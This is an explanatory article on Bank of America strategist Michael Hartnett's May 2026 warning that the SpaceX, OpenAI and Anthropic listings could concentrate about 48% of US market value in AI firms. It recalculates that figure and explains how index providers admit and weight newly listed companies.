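# Michael Hartnett's May 2026 warning that the SpaceX and OpenAI listings would concentrate the stock market in AI

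## What did Michael Hartnett say in May 2026?

On 22 May 2026 Michael Hartnett, chief investment strategist at Bank of America, wrote to the bank's clients that a series of very large share listings could leave a small group of artificial intelligence (AI) companies with about 48% of the value of the US stock market. The companies preparing to list were the rocket company SpaceX and two AI developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). According to Hartnett, only the railroads of the 1880s had ever made up a larger share of the market.

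The warning uses several market terms. A company's market capitalisation is its share price times its number of shares. A stock index combines the values of a chosen set of companies into one number that represents a whole market. The best-known American index, the S&P 500, covers about 500 large companies. A company's index weight is its percentage of the index's total value. Most large indexes count only the free float, meaning the shares that outside investors can trade, and leave out those that founders and other insiders hold or have agreed not to sell yet.

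The difference matters most just after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, because the float is often tiny. According to the Miami Herald's *BofA raises red flag on SpaceX, OpenAI IPOs* (2026), SpaceX planned to sell about $75 billion of shares at a valuation near $1.75 trillion. That full valuation would rank SpaceX among the largest companies in the market, but the shares on sale make up only a little over 4% of it.

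An index fund holds the companies in an index in proportion to their weights, without judging whether any of them is worth its price. When a company joins the index, the fund has to buy its stock. According to Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO*, index funds rarely buy a stock in its first few days of trading, but they then buy large amounts quickly. A saver can therefore end up owning some SpaceX stock without ever choosing to invest in it.

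The last term, bond yield, is the annual return a bond offers at its current price. A bond that pays $5 a year yields 5% if it costs $100 and a bit over 6% if its price drops to $80 (ignoring any gain when the borrower repays), so yields rise when bond prices fall. Rising yields matter to shareholders because they make safe government bonds a better alternative to shares and reduce the value today of profits that a company may earn ten years from now. Both effects could lower share prices in a market where investors have bet heavily on distant AI profits.

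### The market in late May

A few companies accounted for most of the rise in US shares. The S&P 500 had gained about 10% since January, and technology had supplied 85% of that gain, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Fortune (2026) published on 18 May. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, made up 9% of the index. The median stock in the index was 13% below its high of the past year.

Professional investors were buying shares anyway. Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, which Hartnett and Shelekhin (2026) published on 19 May, showed the largest one-month jump on record in their allocation to shares. SpaceX filed its listing documents the next day. OpenAI was aiming to list in September at the earliest, at a valuation near $1 trillion. Anthropic had not announced an IPO, but it had just reported a surprise quarterly profit, and SiliconANGLE's *Mega AI IPOs incoming, Google's agentic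 blitz and Nvidia's next big business* (2026) treated a listing later in the year as a near certainty.

### The note of 22 May

Hartnett makes his arguments in the Flow Show, a weekly note to clients about where investors are moving their money. The January issue, BofA Securities' *Bull Risks*, is typical. It opens with the year's returns on assets from gold to bitcoin, followed by a couple of quotations under the heading "Zeitgeist", a few dense paragraphs of opinion, and many pages of fund flows and indicator readings. The prose is shorthand, often without verbs, which has caused some of the confusion about what Hartnett meant in May.

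The bank's strategists were already writing about "the largest asset bubble in history" in a November 2019 note, Institutional Investor reported at the time. But about a year before the May note, Hartnett regarded AI as only a "mini bubble", according to GMT8 Press' *This is the biggest bubble since the railroad bubble*, a translated Chinese market report.

The May issue was blunter. In *Ground Control to Major TAM*, Hartnett, Shelekhin and colleagues (2026) listed strong prices, a "retail mania" among small investors and falling volatility, and concluded "so bubbly". (The title puns on a David Bowie lyric and "total addressable market", companies' term for the most they could ever hope to sell.) In the sentence that made the news, they wrote: "add mega IPOs to AI big boys and market concentration easily surpasses (~48%)" the bubbles of the 1920s, the "Nifty 50" of the 1970s, Japan in the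 1980s and technology, media and telecoms (TMT) in the 1990s. They added in brackets, "but not railroads in 1880s".

That wording comes from a copy of the note's opening pages on a Chinese research-sharing site. Other parts of the concentration claim rest on accounts by people outside the bank. Jackson, in *AI mega-IPOs could push US market concentration past every bubble*, identified the "big boys" as what the bank calls the AI Big 10: Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, plus the chipmakers Broadcom, AMD and Micron. According to Jackson, the three newcomers in the calculation are SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, the result is 47–48%, and the railroads peaked at 63%.

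Goelzer, an investment firm, reproduced the bank's chart a month later in its *Weekly Market Update* (2026). It shows the other booms peaking at roughly 36% for the utilities and industrial companies of the early twentieth century, 40% for the Nifty Fifty, 44% for Japan and 41% for TMT. The AI Big 10 stood at about 39% in June. These figures aren't all shares of the same market. The Japanese figure is a share of world stocks. Jackson and Goelzer both describe the American figures as shares of the S&P 500, but the title of the bank's chart refers to the whole US market.

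Hartnett named the bond market, not the listings themselves, as what would end the boom, writing that a "surge in bond yields" is "how booms/bubbles end". He wrote of "bond vigilantes on maneuvers". Bond vigilantes are investors who sell government bonds when they lose faith in a government's borrowing or its control of inflation. The yield on 30-year US government bonds had reached a 19-year high that week, according to GMT8 Press. He expected higher borrowing costs to hurt housing, consumer companies, private equity and above all emerging markets first, and he pointed to the Indonesian and Indian currencies, which had collapsed to record lows.

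He also gave clients two prices to watch. A move to $120 in XBI, a fund of biotech shares, would signal that yields were heading sharply higher, while a rise above $85 in XRT, a fund of retailers, would signal that the bond shock would come later. He didn't specify in his shorthand which way XBI would have to move. Ranasinghe (2026), in *Bank Of America Says Mega IPOs Will Add Into The Bubble*, described a drop to $120, while GMT8 Press described a rise. A drop fits the argument better, because biotech companies tend to have their profits far in the future, so their shares fall more than most when yields rise.

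Inflation was the other half of the mechanism, because Hartnett expected "policy tightening", chiefly higher interest rates from central banks, once annual consumer price inflation reached 4–5% in the coming months. It was already 3.8% in April, according to *BofA Warns AI IPOs Could Lift Concentration to 48%*, a short market summary. Jackson also reported the bank's finding that, on the 11 occasions since 1934 when inflation first crossed 4%, the S&P 500 lost an average of 3.5% over the next three months and 6.6% over six.

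*BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* (2026) reported that the bank's Bull & Bear Indicator rose from 7.8 to 8.0 that week, triggering a sell signal. The indicator scores investors' optimism from 0 to 10. The rule is to sell above 8 and buy below 2, on the theory that few buyers remain when nearly everyone has already bought. Hartnett and colleagues attributed the rise to money flowing into technology funds and emerging-market debt, the record jump in fund managers' share allocations, and a fall in the managers' cash to 3.9%. The bank's own private clients were also heavily invested, with a record 65.7% of their $4.5 trillion in stocks and a record low of 9.9% in cash. According to the note, there had been 17 sell signals since 2002, after which global stocks lost an average of 2–3% over two to three months.

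All of this "suggests some profit taking here", Hartnett wrote, but he doubted that many investors would do it, writing "no one cutting longs in stocks before historic IPOs". A "long" is a holding that gains when the price rises. The sentence continues, without punctuation, "big top Policy tightening will come after CPI hits 4-5%", where CPI is the consumer price index. The "big top" could be the market peak that nobody will sell ahead of, or a description of the tightening. Either way, he linked the danger to inflation and interest rates.

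In the note, Hartnett did not commit to a view on whether giant IPOs mark the top of a market. Among the ten largest in history, he found "rocket fuel" for markets after some (Alibaba and the Chinese bank ICBC) and much lower markets 9–12 months after others (Visa and the insurer AIA). He also suggested investments to own once the bubble was over, including consumer shares and small companies that adopt AI.

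The bank discloses that it does and seeks to do business with the companies its research covers, and that this could affect its objectivity. The disclosure is boilerplate, and the January issue carries it too.

### How the press retold it

Most people outside the bank's client list learned of the note second-hand, often through a Bloomberg report or other outlets' summaries of it. This coverage distorted three of the note's numbers.

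The 48% figure was the most badly misreported. It is the AI group's projected share if three more companies joined it, and none of the three had listed by 22 May. The Miami Herald article, which came from the financial site TheStreet, wrongly called it "the 48% peak that defined every major bubble of the past century" and treated it as a threshold that the 1920s, the Nifty Fifty, Japan and the dotcom boom had all crossed. On the bank's own chart, the highest of the four is Japan at 44%, and the highest American figure is 41%. The error probably comes from Hartnett's word order, which puts the bracketed number directly before the word "bubbles".

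The railroads are the only group on the chart that ever reached 48%, so there aren't enough past cases to show what markets do at that level, and Hartnett did not claim there were. The mistake matters because four booms ending at 48% would make it a tested warning level, and the writer treats the number as "historical pattern recognition".

GMT8 Press made a different error, reporting that the AI group's share had already approached 48%. The share was about 40% at the time, according to Traders Union's *SpaceX and OpenAI IPOs could heighten risks in AI sector*, which summarised a Yahoo Finance report. The GMT8 headline about the biggest bubble since the railroads also goes further than the evidence. A group can make up a large share of the market because its profits are large, so concentration alone doesn't establish that the price is too high.

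The 44% is a simpler case. Ranasinghe wrote that technology "already accounts for over 44%" of the S&P 500, and the Miami Herald article has the same figure. It is a statement about the index as it stood in May, in the reporters' words, and they did not attribute it to Hartnett. A reader who sees 44% and 48% in neighbouring paragraphs will naturally subtract one from the other and conclude that the listings would add four points. But the two numbers count different companies. The official technology sector leaves out Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, as Livewire Markets' *To Infinity and Beyond…SpaceX's IPO* points out, and all three belong to the AI Big 10. The sector also takes in many software and hardware companies that are not among the ten. The right starting point for the 48% is the AI group's own 40%, which makes the projected jump about eight points. (It doesn't help that 44% is also Japan's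 peak on the bank's chart. The match is a coincidence.)

Global stocks fell by an average of 2–3% after earlier sell signals. That figure is not an estimate of the IPOs' effect, though it is easy to read it that way because the sell signal and the listings share a paragraph in the note and a headline in much of the coverage. Fund flows and survey answers pushed the indicator to 8.0 in May, and the average would have been the same if SpaceX had stayed private. The average is also a weak forecast because outcomes varied widely, with a hit ratio of about 60% and worst falls of 15–20%, according to the note.

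The accounts also differ from the note on timing. *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* adds "just not yet" to the case for taking profits, and GMT8 Press turned the remark about nobody selling into advice to wait until the IPOs were complete and inflation had led to tighter policy. Hartnett's phrase was "some profit taking here", where "here" is market shorthand for "at current prices". His note from the week before supports this reading, since it called early June "ripe for taking some off table", as quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *BofA's Hartnett Says Stock Market Ripe for Profit Taking in June* (2026), and SpaceX, the first of the three companies to list, was not due to start trading until 12 June.

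## How is the figure of nearly half worked out, and does it hold?

Neither Hartnett's sentence nor the press accounts of it show how the 48% was calculated. The calculation needs only the values of the index, the AI Big 10 and the companies about to list. The figures available in late May 2026 give about 44%.

Suppose a group of companies holds a share s of an index. New companies then join both the group and the index, and their combined value equals a fraction x of what the index was worth before. The group's new share is:

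new share = (s + x) / (1 + x)

The x appears twice because the new companies enlarge both the group and the whole index. If the index is worth $100 and the group $40, adding $5 of new AI companies brings the group to $45 and the index to $105, so the group's share rises from 40% to 42.9%, not 45%.

The formula assumes that the prices of existing shares don't change and that no company leaves the index. The S&P 500 does drop members to make room for new ones, but the smallest each make up only about 0.02% of it, so removing three would make no visible difference. The assumption about prices matters more.

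### The index and the ten companies

The S&P 500 was worth $58.44 trillion at the end of March, according to AllMind's *Spring 2026 Snapshot Of The S&P 500's Market Cap*. The index had risen about 14.5% by 22 May, the day of the note, which puts its value then at roughly $66.9 trillion.

The values of the ten companies below come from Stock Analysis' *Stock Screener* and are based on share prices from about 20 May. The weights come from US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026) and date from 7 May. Alphabet has two classes of shares in the index, and the table combines their weights.

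| Company | Value, about 20 May ($ trillion) | Share of the S&P 500, 7 May |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5.41 | 7.78% |
| Alphabet | 4.71 | 7.19% |
| Apple | 4.44 | 6.41% |
| Microsoft | 3.13 | 4.59% |
| Amazon | 2.85 | 4.36% |
| Broadcom | 1.98 | 3.03% |
| Tesla | 1.57 | 2.39% |
| Meta | 1.54 | 2.30% |
| Micron | 0.83 | 1.25% |
| AMD | 0.73 | 1.10% |
| **AI Big 10** | **27.2** | **40.4%** |

Dividing $27.2 trillion by $66.9 trillion gives 40.6%, almost the same as the sum of the weights two weeks earlier. It also matches the starting share of about 40% that Traders Union attributed to the bank.

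US500 describes its weights as adjusted for free float, but they appear to be based on full market value. Walmart's weight of 1.55%, for example, corresponds to about $1.04 trillion, the value of the entire company, including the large block of shares that its founding family holds. This is probably why Nvidia is at 7.8% in the table when Goldman Sachs had it at 9%. A free-float adjustment leaves out closely held shares, which raises the weights of companies held mostly by outside investors.

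The match at 40% also means that the bank's starting figure is almost certainly a share of the S&P 500 rather than of the whole US market. The whole market includes thousands of smaller companies that are not in the S&P 500, so the same ten companies must make up less than 40% of it.

### What the newcomers were expected to be worth

SpaceX, which had already filed for its listing, was the easiest to value. Most reports valued it at $1.75 trillion, and Neuberger Berman's *CIO Weekly Perspectives* and Advisor Perspectives (2026) rounded up to $1.8 trillion.

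Estimates of OpenAI's value ranged from $830 billion, which Miller (2026) used in *Impact of SpaceX and OpenAI Mega-IPOs on Technology Stock Concentration* on the day of the note, to $1 trillion in the Miami Herald article. Anthropic's valuation was the least certain of the three. According to Neuberger Berman, OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised private money earlier in the year at valuations approaching $1 trillion. By 12 June, Bloomberg reports cited by Advisor Perspectives said each could seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion in its IPO. Bole (2026), writing for the investment firm Future Standard, used $1.4 trillion for Anthropic, based on news reports up to 1 June.

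Estimates of the combined value of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic differ by more than a trillion dollars. The Miami Herald article cited a Bloomberg figure approaching $3 trillion. Subtracting the values of SpaceX and OpenAI from that leaves only $250–420 billion for Anthropic, so the figure probably uses an older valuation of the company. The investment adviser Cambridge Associates expected a total approaching $4 trillion. A reasonable middle estimate for late May is $3.75 trillion, with SpaceX at $1.75 trillion and OpenAI and Anthropic at $1 trillion each.

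### The result

In the middle case, the three companies are worth 5.6% of the existing index. The formula then gives (0.406 + 0.056) / (1 + 0.056), or 43.8%. The listings would raise the group's share by a little over three percentage points, less than half the eight points in the bank's figure.

The choice of valuations hardly affects this. The table below shows the calculation for each combined total. The last two columns show the starting share needed to reach 48% and the result of a faulty calculation that adds the newcomers to the group but not to the index.

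| Combined value of the three | New share | Starting share needed for 48% | Newcomers left out of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.0 trillion | 43.2% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| $3.75 trillion (middle case) | 43.8% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| $4.0 trillion | 44.0% | 44.9% | 46.6% |
| $4.15 trillion (Bole's inputs) | 44.1% | 44.8% | 46.9% |

All of these use full market values, which is generous to the bank's figure, because the newcomers' free-float weights would start out far lower.

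To raise the group's share from 40.6% to 48%, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would need a combined value of about $9.4 trillion, two and a half times the middle case. Starting from a round 40%, they would need about $10.3 trillion. Even the highest valuation in the coverage would not be enough. The television commentator Jim Cramer, quoted in the Miami Herald article, warned that a shortage of shares could send SpaceX towards $5 trillion. With OpenAI and Anthropic still at $1 trillion each, that would bring the group's share to 46.3%.

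### Where the extra four points could come from

One possible explanation is that the bank started from a different share. Its figure seems to require a starting share of about 45%, close to the 44% that Ranasinghe gave for technology. Starting from 44% and adding $3.75 trillion of listings gives 47.0%, the bottom of the 47–48% range that Jackson reported, and starting slightly higher gives 48%. Miller also described the 48% as the technology sector's share of indexes like the S&P 500, not the share of a list of named companies.

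The arithmetic of this explanation works well, but it conflicts with the bank's own chart, which plots the AI Big 10. Someone would have had to calculate the 48% from one group of companies and label it as another group's share. That could have happened in a weekly note, but it would then be odd for Traders Union to report the starting share as 40%.

The other candidate is the faulty sum in the last column of the table, which keeps the correct starting share. Hartnett's phrase "add mega IPOs to AI big boys" comes close to describing it. With $4.15 trillion of listings, the result is 46.9%, which rounds to 47%. Reaching 48% would take about $4.9 trillion, which is more than anyone in the coverage forecast for the three together but much closer to those forecasts than $9.4 trillion.

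A smaller estimate of the index's value would also help produce the figure of nearly half. If the total were $64.5 trillion and excluded the newcomers, the middle case would come to exactly 48%, but the ten existing companies would then have started at 42%, not 40%.

It seems more likely that the bank left the newcomers out of the total, because this explanation departs least from the reported inputs, but that is a guess. The bank could also have used private forecasts of what the companies would be worth some time after listing, in which case the 48% would be as much a forecast of share prices as a calculation about IPOs.

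Rising share prices could close the gap, so it need not reflect a mistake. After the listings in the middle case, the thirteen companies would be worth about $31 trillion and the rest of the index just under $40 trillion. If the thirteen then rose by 18% while the rest stayed flat, their share would reach 48%. That is a large rise, but the technology sector index returned 19.8% in May alone, while the rest of the S&P 500 lost 0.5%, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dashboard* (2026). A share of 48% was therefore plausible if the boom continued, though the listings themselves would supply less than half of the increase.

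The correction also weakens the comparison with past booms, because a share of 44% would only match Japan's peak on the bank's chart rather than "easily" surpass it.

### Why the published measures disagree

Figures from mid-2026 for how much of the US market was concentrated in a few companies ranged from 37% to above 44%, mainly because they counted different companies.

| Measure, as a share of the S&P 500 | Figure | Date in 2026 | Reported by |
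|---|---|---|---|
| "Technology", not defined | above 44% | 22–24 May | Ranasinghe; Miami Herald |
| Ten largest companies | 41% | 18 May | Lichtenberg |
| AI Big 10 | 40.4% | 7 May | sum of US500 weights |
| AI Big 10 | about 39% | June | Goelzer |
| "Top nine names" | 37.7% | 24 May | Miami Herald |
| Information technology sector | 37% | 12 May | Cambridge Associates |
| Information technology sector | 40.6% | 29 May | S&P Dow Jones Indices |

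The 41% in Lichtenberg (2026), *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, is the share of the ten largest companies in the index, which were not the same ten as the AI Big 10. On the US500 weights, Walmart and Berkshire Hathaway, an insurance and investment company, were both larger than Micron and AMD. Replacing Micron and AMD with them raises the total from 40.4% to 41.1%. The two totals are close only because these four companies are small compared with Nvidia or Apple.

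The article's figure of 37.7% for the "top nine names" seems to come from counting share lines rather than companies. Alphabet's two classes of shares have separate lines in the index, so the nine largest lines belong to eight companies. Those lines added up to 38.05% on 7 May. Including Walmart, the ninth company, would have brought the total to 39.6%, which is much further from the article's figure.

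Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* put the official information technology sector at 37% of the index, above its level in the late 1990s. Less than three weeks later it was 40.6%, because technology shares were rising quickly in May while most of the market was not.

The 44% figure is too high for the official sector at either date, so the reporters must have been using a wider definition. They didn't explain what it included. Adding the whole communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, would have brought the total to 49.6% at the end of May, according to weights from S&P Dow Jones Indices. So the 44% probably includes some of that sector's companies but not all. It's a poor basis for calculations because nobody can tell whether a newly listed company would belong to the group.

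The 39% figure for AI stocks' share of the S&P 500 comes from Hartnett's June note for the bank, according to *“空头”美银Hartnett：美股牛市的命运取决于“中选和伊朗”*, a Chinese report on the note by Zhao Ying (赵颖). It matches the chart that Goelzer reproduced that month. It is also the strongest evidence against a starting share of 44% or 45%, because the same strategist gave it only a few weeks after the warning.

The choice of market affects the figure even more than the choice of companies. According to Cambridge Associates, the ten largest US companies made up 41% of the S&P 500 but only about 25% of the MSCI All Country World Index, which covers shares in rich and developing countries. An investor in a global index fund therefore had much less of their money in those ten companies than an investor in an S&P 500 fund.

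### A similar projection from Future Standard

A second firm, Future Standard, reached nearly the same result as the bank. Bole projected that the ten largest US technology stocks, together with SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, could make up "nearly half" of the S&P 500 by the end of 2027. The firm presented the projection as an illustration and used it to argue for investing in mid-sized private companies.

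The projection has the same gap as the bank's. In the notes to it, Bole values SpaceX at $1.75 trillion, OpenAI at $1 trillion and Anthropic at $1.4 trillion. These add up to $4.15 trillion, but the text gives the total as $3.6 trillion. The smaller total would raise the starting share of 40.6% to 43.7%, and the larger would raise it to 44.1%.

A different choice of ten companies can't account for the rest of the gap. On the Stock Analysis values, the AI Big 10 are already the ten largest US technology companies, broadly defined, so a stricter definition would replace some of them with smaller ones and lower the starting share. The 2027 date doesn't explain the gap either, because the projection holds the existing companies at their 1 June weights and assumes no further rise in their prices. The late May rally may have lifted the starting share somewhat, but the group would have had to start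 at about 45% to reach 48%, and it was at 39% three weeks later.

If Future Standard also left the newcomers out of the total, its inputs would give 46.9%, which is arguably nearly half. The projection appeared after the bank's widely reported note and used almost the same companies, so it may not be an independent estimate.

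## How and when do newly listed companies enter the indexes?

The firm that runs an index decides, under published rules, whether to admit a newly listed company, when, and how much of its value to count. By 5 December 2026, SpaceX had entered most of the main US indexes and Anthropic was starting to enter them, while OpenAI had not yet listed. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic was in the S&P 500, the index that Hartnett's 48% figure appears to refer to, and under current rules neither can join before June 2027.

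### The entry rules in late 2026

The Nasdaq-100 holds about 100 of the largest nonfinancial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. The Russell 1000 and MSCI USA cover large and medium-sized US companies, and the CRSP US Total Market Index covers nearly all of them. (CRSP is the Center for Research in Security Prices, whose indexes now belong to Morningstar.)

| Index | Usual wait | Wait for a very large IPO | Profit test | Minimum float |
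|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 12 months | 12 months | Latest quarter, and latest four combined | 10% |
| Nasdaq-100 | 3 months | 15 trading days | None | None, but a low float limits the weight |
| Russell 1000 | Next quarterly review | 5 trading days | None | 5%, reachable within 12 months |
| MSCI USA | 3 months | 10 trading days | None | 15%, with exceptions for large companies |
| CRSP US Total Market | Regular review | 5 trading days | None | Admitted SpaceX at about 5% |

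Three of the five providers reconsidered their rules in 2026 with these listings in mind. In April, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed halving the S&P 500's waiting period to six months and exempting what it called MegaCap companies from the 10% float requirement and the profit test. Under these proposals, SpaceX could have joined the index in mid-December.

On 4 June, eight days before SpaceX began trading, S&P Dow Jones Indices rejected all three changes, saying that a company's size alone did not justify an exception. The profit test was the hardest for SpaceX to meet, since it lost $4.94 billion in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. However, S&P relaxed the float rule for its total-market indexes. A company with less than 10% of its shares trading can now enter them if the tradable shares are worth at least a tenth of the total value of the index's 100th-largest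 company.

Since 1 May Nasdaq, by contrast, has let a newcomer join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days if its full market value would rank among the index's top 40 members. Nasdaq ranks the company on its seventh trading day and announces the decision on the tenth (Nasdaq 2026). The usual wait gives a new share price time to settle, but Nasdaq argues that famous companies attract enough trading for their prices to settle faster. As of March only a company worth more than about $100 billion would have qualified. Nasdaq's rulebook doesn't require the newcomer to replace an existing member, so the index can temporarily hold more than 100 companies.

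FTSE Russell previously admitted IPOs only at quarterly reviews, but in May it added a fast entry rule. To qualify, a company's shares on sale must be worth more than the whole of the 500th-largest US company, about $17.5 billion. FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) reports that no IPO of the previous five years would have qualified. FTSE Russell still requires outside investors to hold at least 5% of the shares and 5% of the votes, but a company can now enter below those levels if expiring lock-ups will lift it above them within 12 months.

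MSCI and CRSP already had ways to add large new listings quickly. MSCI's *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (2026) explains that large companies can qualify with less than the normal 15% float, and MSCI left its rules unchanged. CRSP has had a five-day route to inclusion since 2011, according to Morningstar. In its other index families, Morningstar (2026) replaced a flat 10% float minimum in April with one that admits companies whose tradable shares are valuable enough.

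Some investors and a public official objected to the changes. Nasdaq's 2026 summary of the responses to its consultation records several individual investors, writing in nearly identical words, who feared that a shorter wait would steer index money into unproven or overvalued companies. In the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell*, the city's chief financial officer asked FTSE Russell to reconsider and to publish the analysis behind its decision. Nasdaq has a commercial interest in the index's entry rules because it competes for listings as well as running the index. Some companies have moved their shares to the exchange partly to get into the Nasdaq-100, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

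### How free float sets the weight

Most indexes weight companies by free float, the value of the shares available for public trading, so a new company's entry affects them less than its full valuation suggests. If SpaceX joined an index worth $65 trillion, its weight at its full valuation of $1.75 trillion would be 1.75 / (65 + 1.75), or 2.6%. If only the $75 billion of shares on sale counted, its weight would be 0.075 / (65 + 0.075), or a little over 0.1%.

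The table shows how that weight would grow as more shares became tradable, if the share price stayed the same. The last column shows the value the Nasdaq-100 would count, assuming SpaceX had listed all its shares.

| Tradable share of SpaceX | Value at float | Weight in a $65 trillion index | Value counted in the Nasdaq-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (at listing) | $75 billion | 0.12% | $225 billion |
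| 10% | $175 billion | 0.27% | $525 billion |
| 25% | $438 billion | 0.67% | $1,313 billion |
| 50% | $875 billion | 1.3% | $1,750 billion |
| 100% | $1,750 billion | 2.6% | $1,750 billion |

Morningstar reported that SpaceX entered the CRSP US Total Market Index at a weight of 0.15%, with $109.2 billion of tradable shares. The weight was slightly higher than in the first row of the table because the shares had risen after the IPO. SpaceX was the index's 106th-largest member by weight, although it was one of the largest US companies by total value.

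Reports of SpaceX's float range from 4% to 7%, partly because they calculate it as a percentage of different share totals. Reuters' 7% was a percentage of the listed stock. Founders often keep part of their stake in a class of shares that doesn't trade on the exchange, and leaving that class out of the total raises the float percentage.

The float will grow as lock-ups end. SpaceX's lock-ups last between 180 and 366 days, FTSE Russell says. If the count starts on the first day of trading, shares would be released between about 9 December 2026 and the middle of June 2027. The index weight won't rise day by day, because FTSE Russell and Nasdaq update floats at quarterly reviews and ignore releases that haven't happened yet, while S&P Dow Jones Indices may spread a very large increase over several steps. SpaceX may never reach the level in the bottom row of the table, because providers normally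 continue to exclude a controlling founder's shares after the lock-up ends.

SpaceX would noticeably affect a narrow index even if only some of its shares were publicly traded. MSCI's *What the SpaceX IPO Means for Investors* simulated a 25% float and found that SpaceX would have made up 4.8% of an index of the communication services companies in MSCI USA.

All this reduces the listings' immediate effect on concentration. If SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic each entered a $65 trillion index with $75 billion of tradable shares, the AI group's share would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with a little over three points if they entered at full value. Morgan (2026), a portfolio manager at State Street, made a similar estimate in *Mega-cap IPOs* for five large private companies before any of them listed. Morgan calculated that the five would make up 7.3% of the S&P 500 at full value but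 less than 0.5% at their likely floats.

### The Nasdaq-100's different formula

The Nasdaq-100 normally weights a company by the full value of its listed shares, not just its free float (the shares available to trade). If the float is less than a third of the listed shares, Nasdaq instead counts three times the float, which gives the company a smaller weight than counting all its listed shares would.

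Nasdaq has changed its rules for companies with a small float twice in two years. Before June 2024, these companies entered at their full listed value. Nasdaq then barred any company with a float below 10%, so a company with 9.9% of its shares trading stayed out, while one with 10% entered at full weight. That rule would have excluded SpaceX. Nasdaq first proposed replacing it by counting five times a company's float, and settled on three times after the consultation.

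SpaceX therefore counted for about $300 billion in the Nasdaq-100 instead of more than $2 trillion, according to Quartz (2026), and JPMorgan put its weight at about 1.3%. That is nearly nine times its weight in the CRSP index. The multiplier accounts for a factor of three, and the rest is because the Nasdaq-100 covers far fewer companies.

Index funds won't need more shares than are available to trade, as a worked example from Nasdaq shows. In it, a company worth $1 trillion floats 6% of its shares, worth $60 billion. The index counts the company at $180 billion, about 1% of the index's total value, so funds with $600 billion tracking the index must buy about $6 billion of the stock.

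The tracking funds in the example own about 3.3% of the index ($600 billion out of $18 trillion), so with ordinary float weighting they would buy 3.3% of any newcomer's tradable shares. Tripling the counted value raises that purchase to 10% of the float.

### What index funds buy and what they sell

An index fund that has to buy SpaceX can use new deposits if savers are paying in that week. Otherwise, it sells a small part of every other holding. A $100 billion fund adding SpaceX at 0.15% buys $150 million of the stock and sells 0.15% of each existing holding, so a $7 billion position in Nvidia shrinks by about $10 million. The AI Big 10 make up roughly a third of a fund that covers the whole US market, so selling their shares raises roughly a third of the cash.

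Most index funds trade as close as they can to the moment the index changes, because trading at any other price would make their returns differ from the index's. The Russell indexes changed at the close of trading on 26 June. Randewich reported in *SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next* that about $19 billion of SpaceX shares were traded that day, almost half of it in the last few minutes.

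Vanguard's *A small step for SpaceX; not a giant leap for indexing* (2026) lists 14 Vanguard funds that together owned about $6.2 billion of SpaceX four days later. Half of that was in the $2.3 trillion Total Stock Market fund, where SpaceX made up 0.14% of assets, or $14 of every $10,000 invested.

SpaceX made up a much larger share of Vanguard's Extended Market fund, at 1.19%. That fund holds US companies outside the S&P 500, so the decision to keep SpaceX out of the index placed it among much smaller companies. If SpaceX joins the S&P 500, the Extended Market fund will have to sell its whole stake while S&P 500 funds buy.

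SpaceX's sector label could also have placed it mostly in value indexes, which hold stocks that are cheap relative to their profits or assets. FTSE Russell classes companies by where their revenue comes from, and it expected to label SpaceX a telecommunications business because so much of its revenue comes from its Starlink internet service. The average telecommunications company counts as 82% value and 18% growth. FTSE Russell reserved the right to override that average, and it appears to have done so, since Vanguard's Russell 1000 Growth fund held 0.24% in SpaceX and its Value fund held 0.02%.

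Estimates of the total buying are less certain. *SpaceX Joins the Russell 1000* (2026) put the forced purchases at about $25 billion in its account of the Russell rebalancing. At SpaceX's weight of 0.13%, purchases that large would require about $19 trillion in funds tracking the Russell indexes, roughly six times the $3.2 trillion that McGee, Krauskopf and Sen reported for the three largest exchange-traded funds following the S&P 500. The $25 billion makes more sense as a total for all the indexes together, which would roughly match the forecasting firm Intropic's estimate that index funds would own about 30% of SpaceX's tradable shares within 15 days of the listing.

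Because of that estimate, Yu (2026) reported fears in *Early Inclusion of SpaceX in Major Indices Sparks Warning of 'Reflexive Loop'* that index buying would push up the price and so cause more index buying. A higher price alone wouldn't make index funds buy more, because once a fund owns a stock at the right weight, a price rise increases the value of its holding and the stock's index weight together. A loop would form only if other investors bought in the hope of selling to the funds at a higher price, or if savers put in new money because prices had risen.

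### Funds that cannot match the index

Some funds can't hold as much of the largest companies as the index does. Under the US Investment Company Act of 1940, a fund that calls itself diversified can put only 25% of its assets into positions that each exceed 5% of the total. The limit applies when the fund buys, so a fund doesn't breach it just because prices rise.

In early May, Nvidia, Alphabet and Apple were each above 5% of the S&P 500 and together made up 21.4% of it. Microsoft was at 4.6%. If it had risen past 5%, the four would have made up more than 26% of the index, and a diversified fund could not have bought them all at their index weights. Ordinary European funds usually can't hold more than 10% in any one company, and Nvidia's weight was already 9% by Goldman Sachs' measure.

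Since 2019, US regulators have let index funds exceed the diversification limit when the index does, so the limit mostly constrains managers who choose their own shares. Many of them also have internal risk limits, as Ranasinghe pointed out. When the largest companies rise, these managers lag behind the index even if they like those companies. But SpaceX and Anthropic barely add to this problem. Even at full value, SpaceX would make up less than 3% of a $65 trillion index, well under the 5% line, and adding it would slightly reduce the weights of the companies above it.

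### Does index buying move prices?

Joining the S&P 500 used to raise a company's share price substantially. In *The Disappearing Index Effect*, Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that between the announcement and the day of entry, new members beat the market by an average of more than 7% in the 1990s but less than 1% in the 2010s, even though far more money followed the index by then. Traders had learned to predict additions and have shares ready to sell to index funds. Many new members also moved up from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, so funds tracking that index were selling their shares as S&P 500 funds were buying them.

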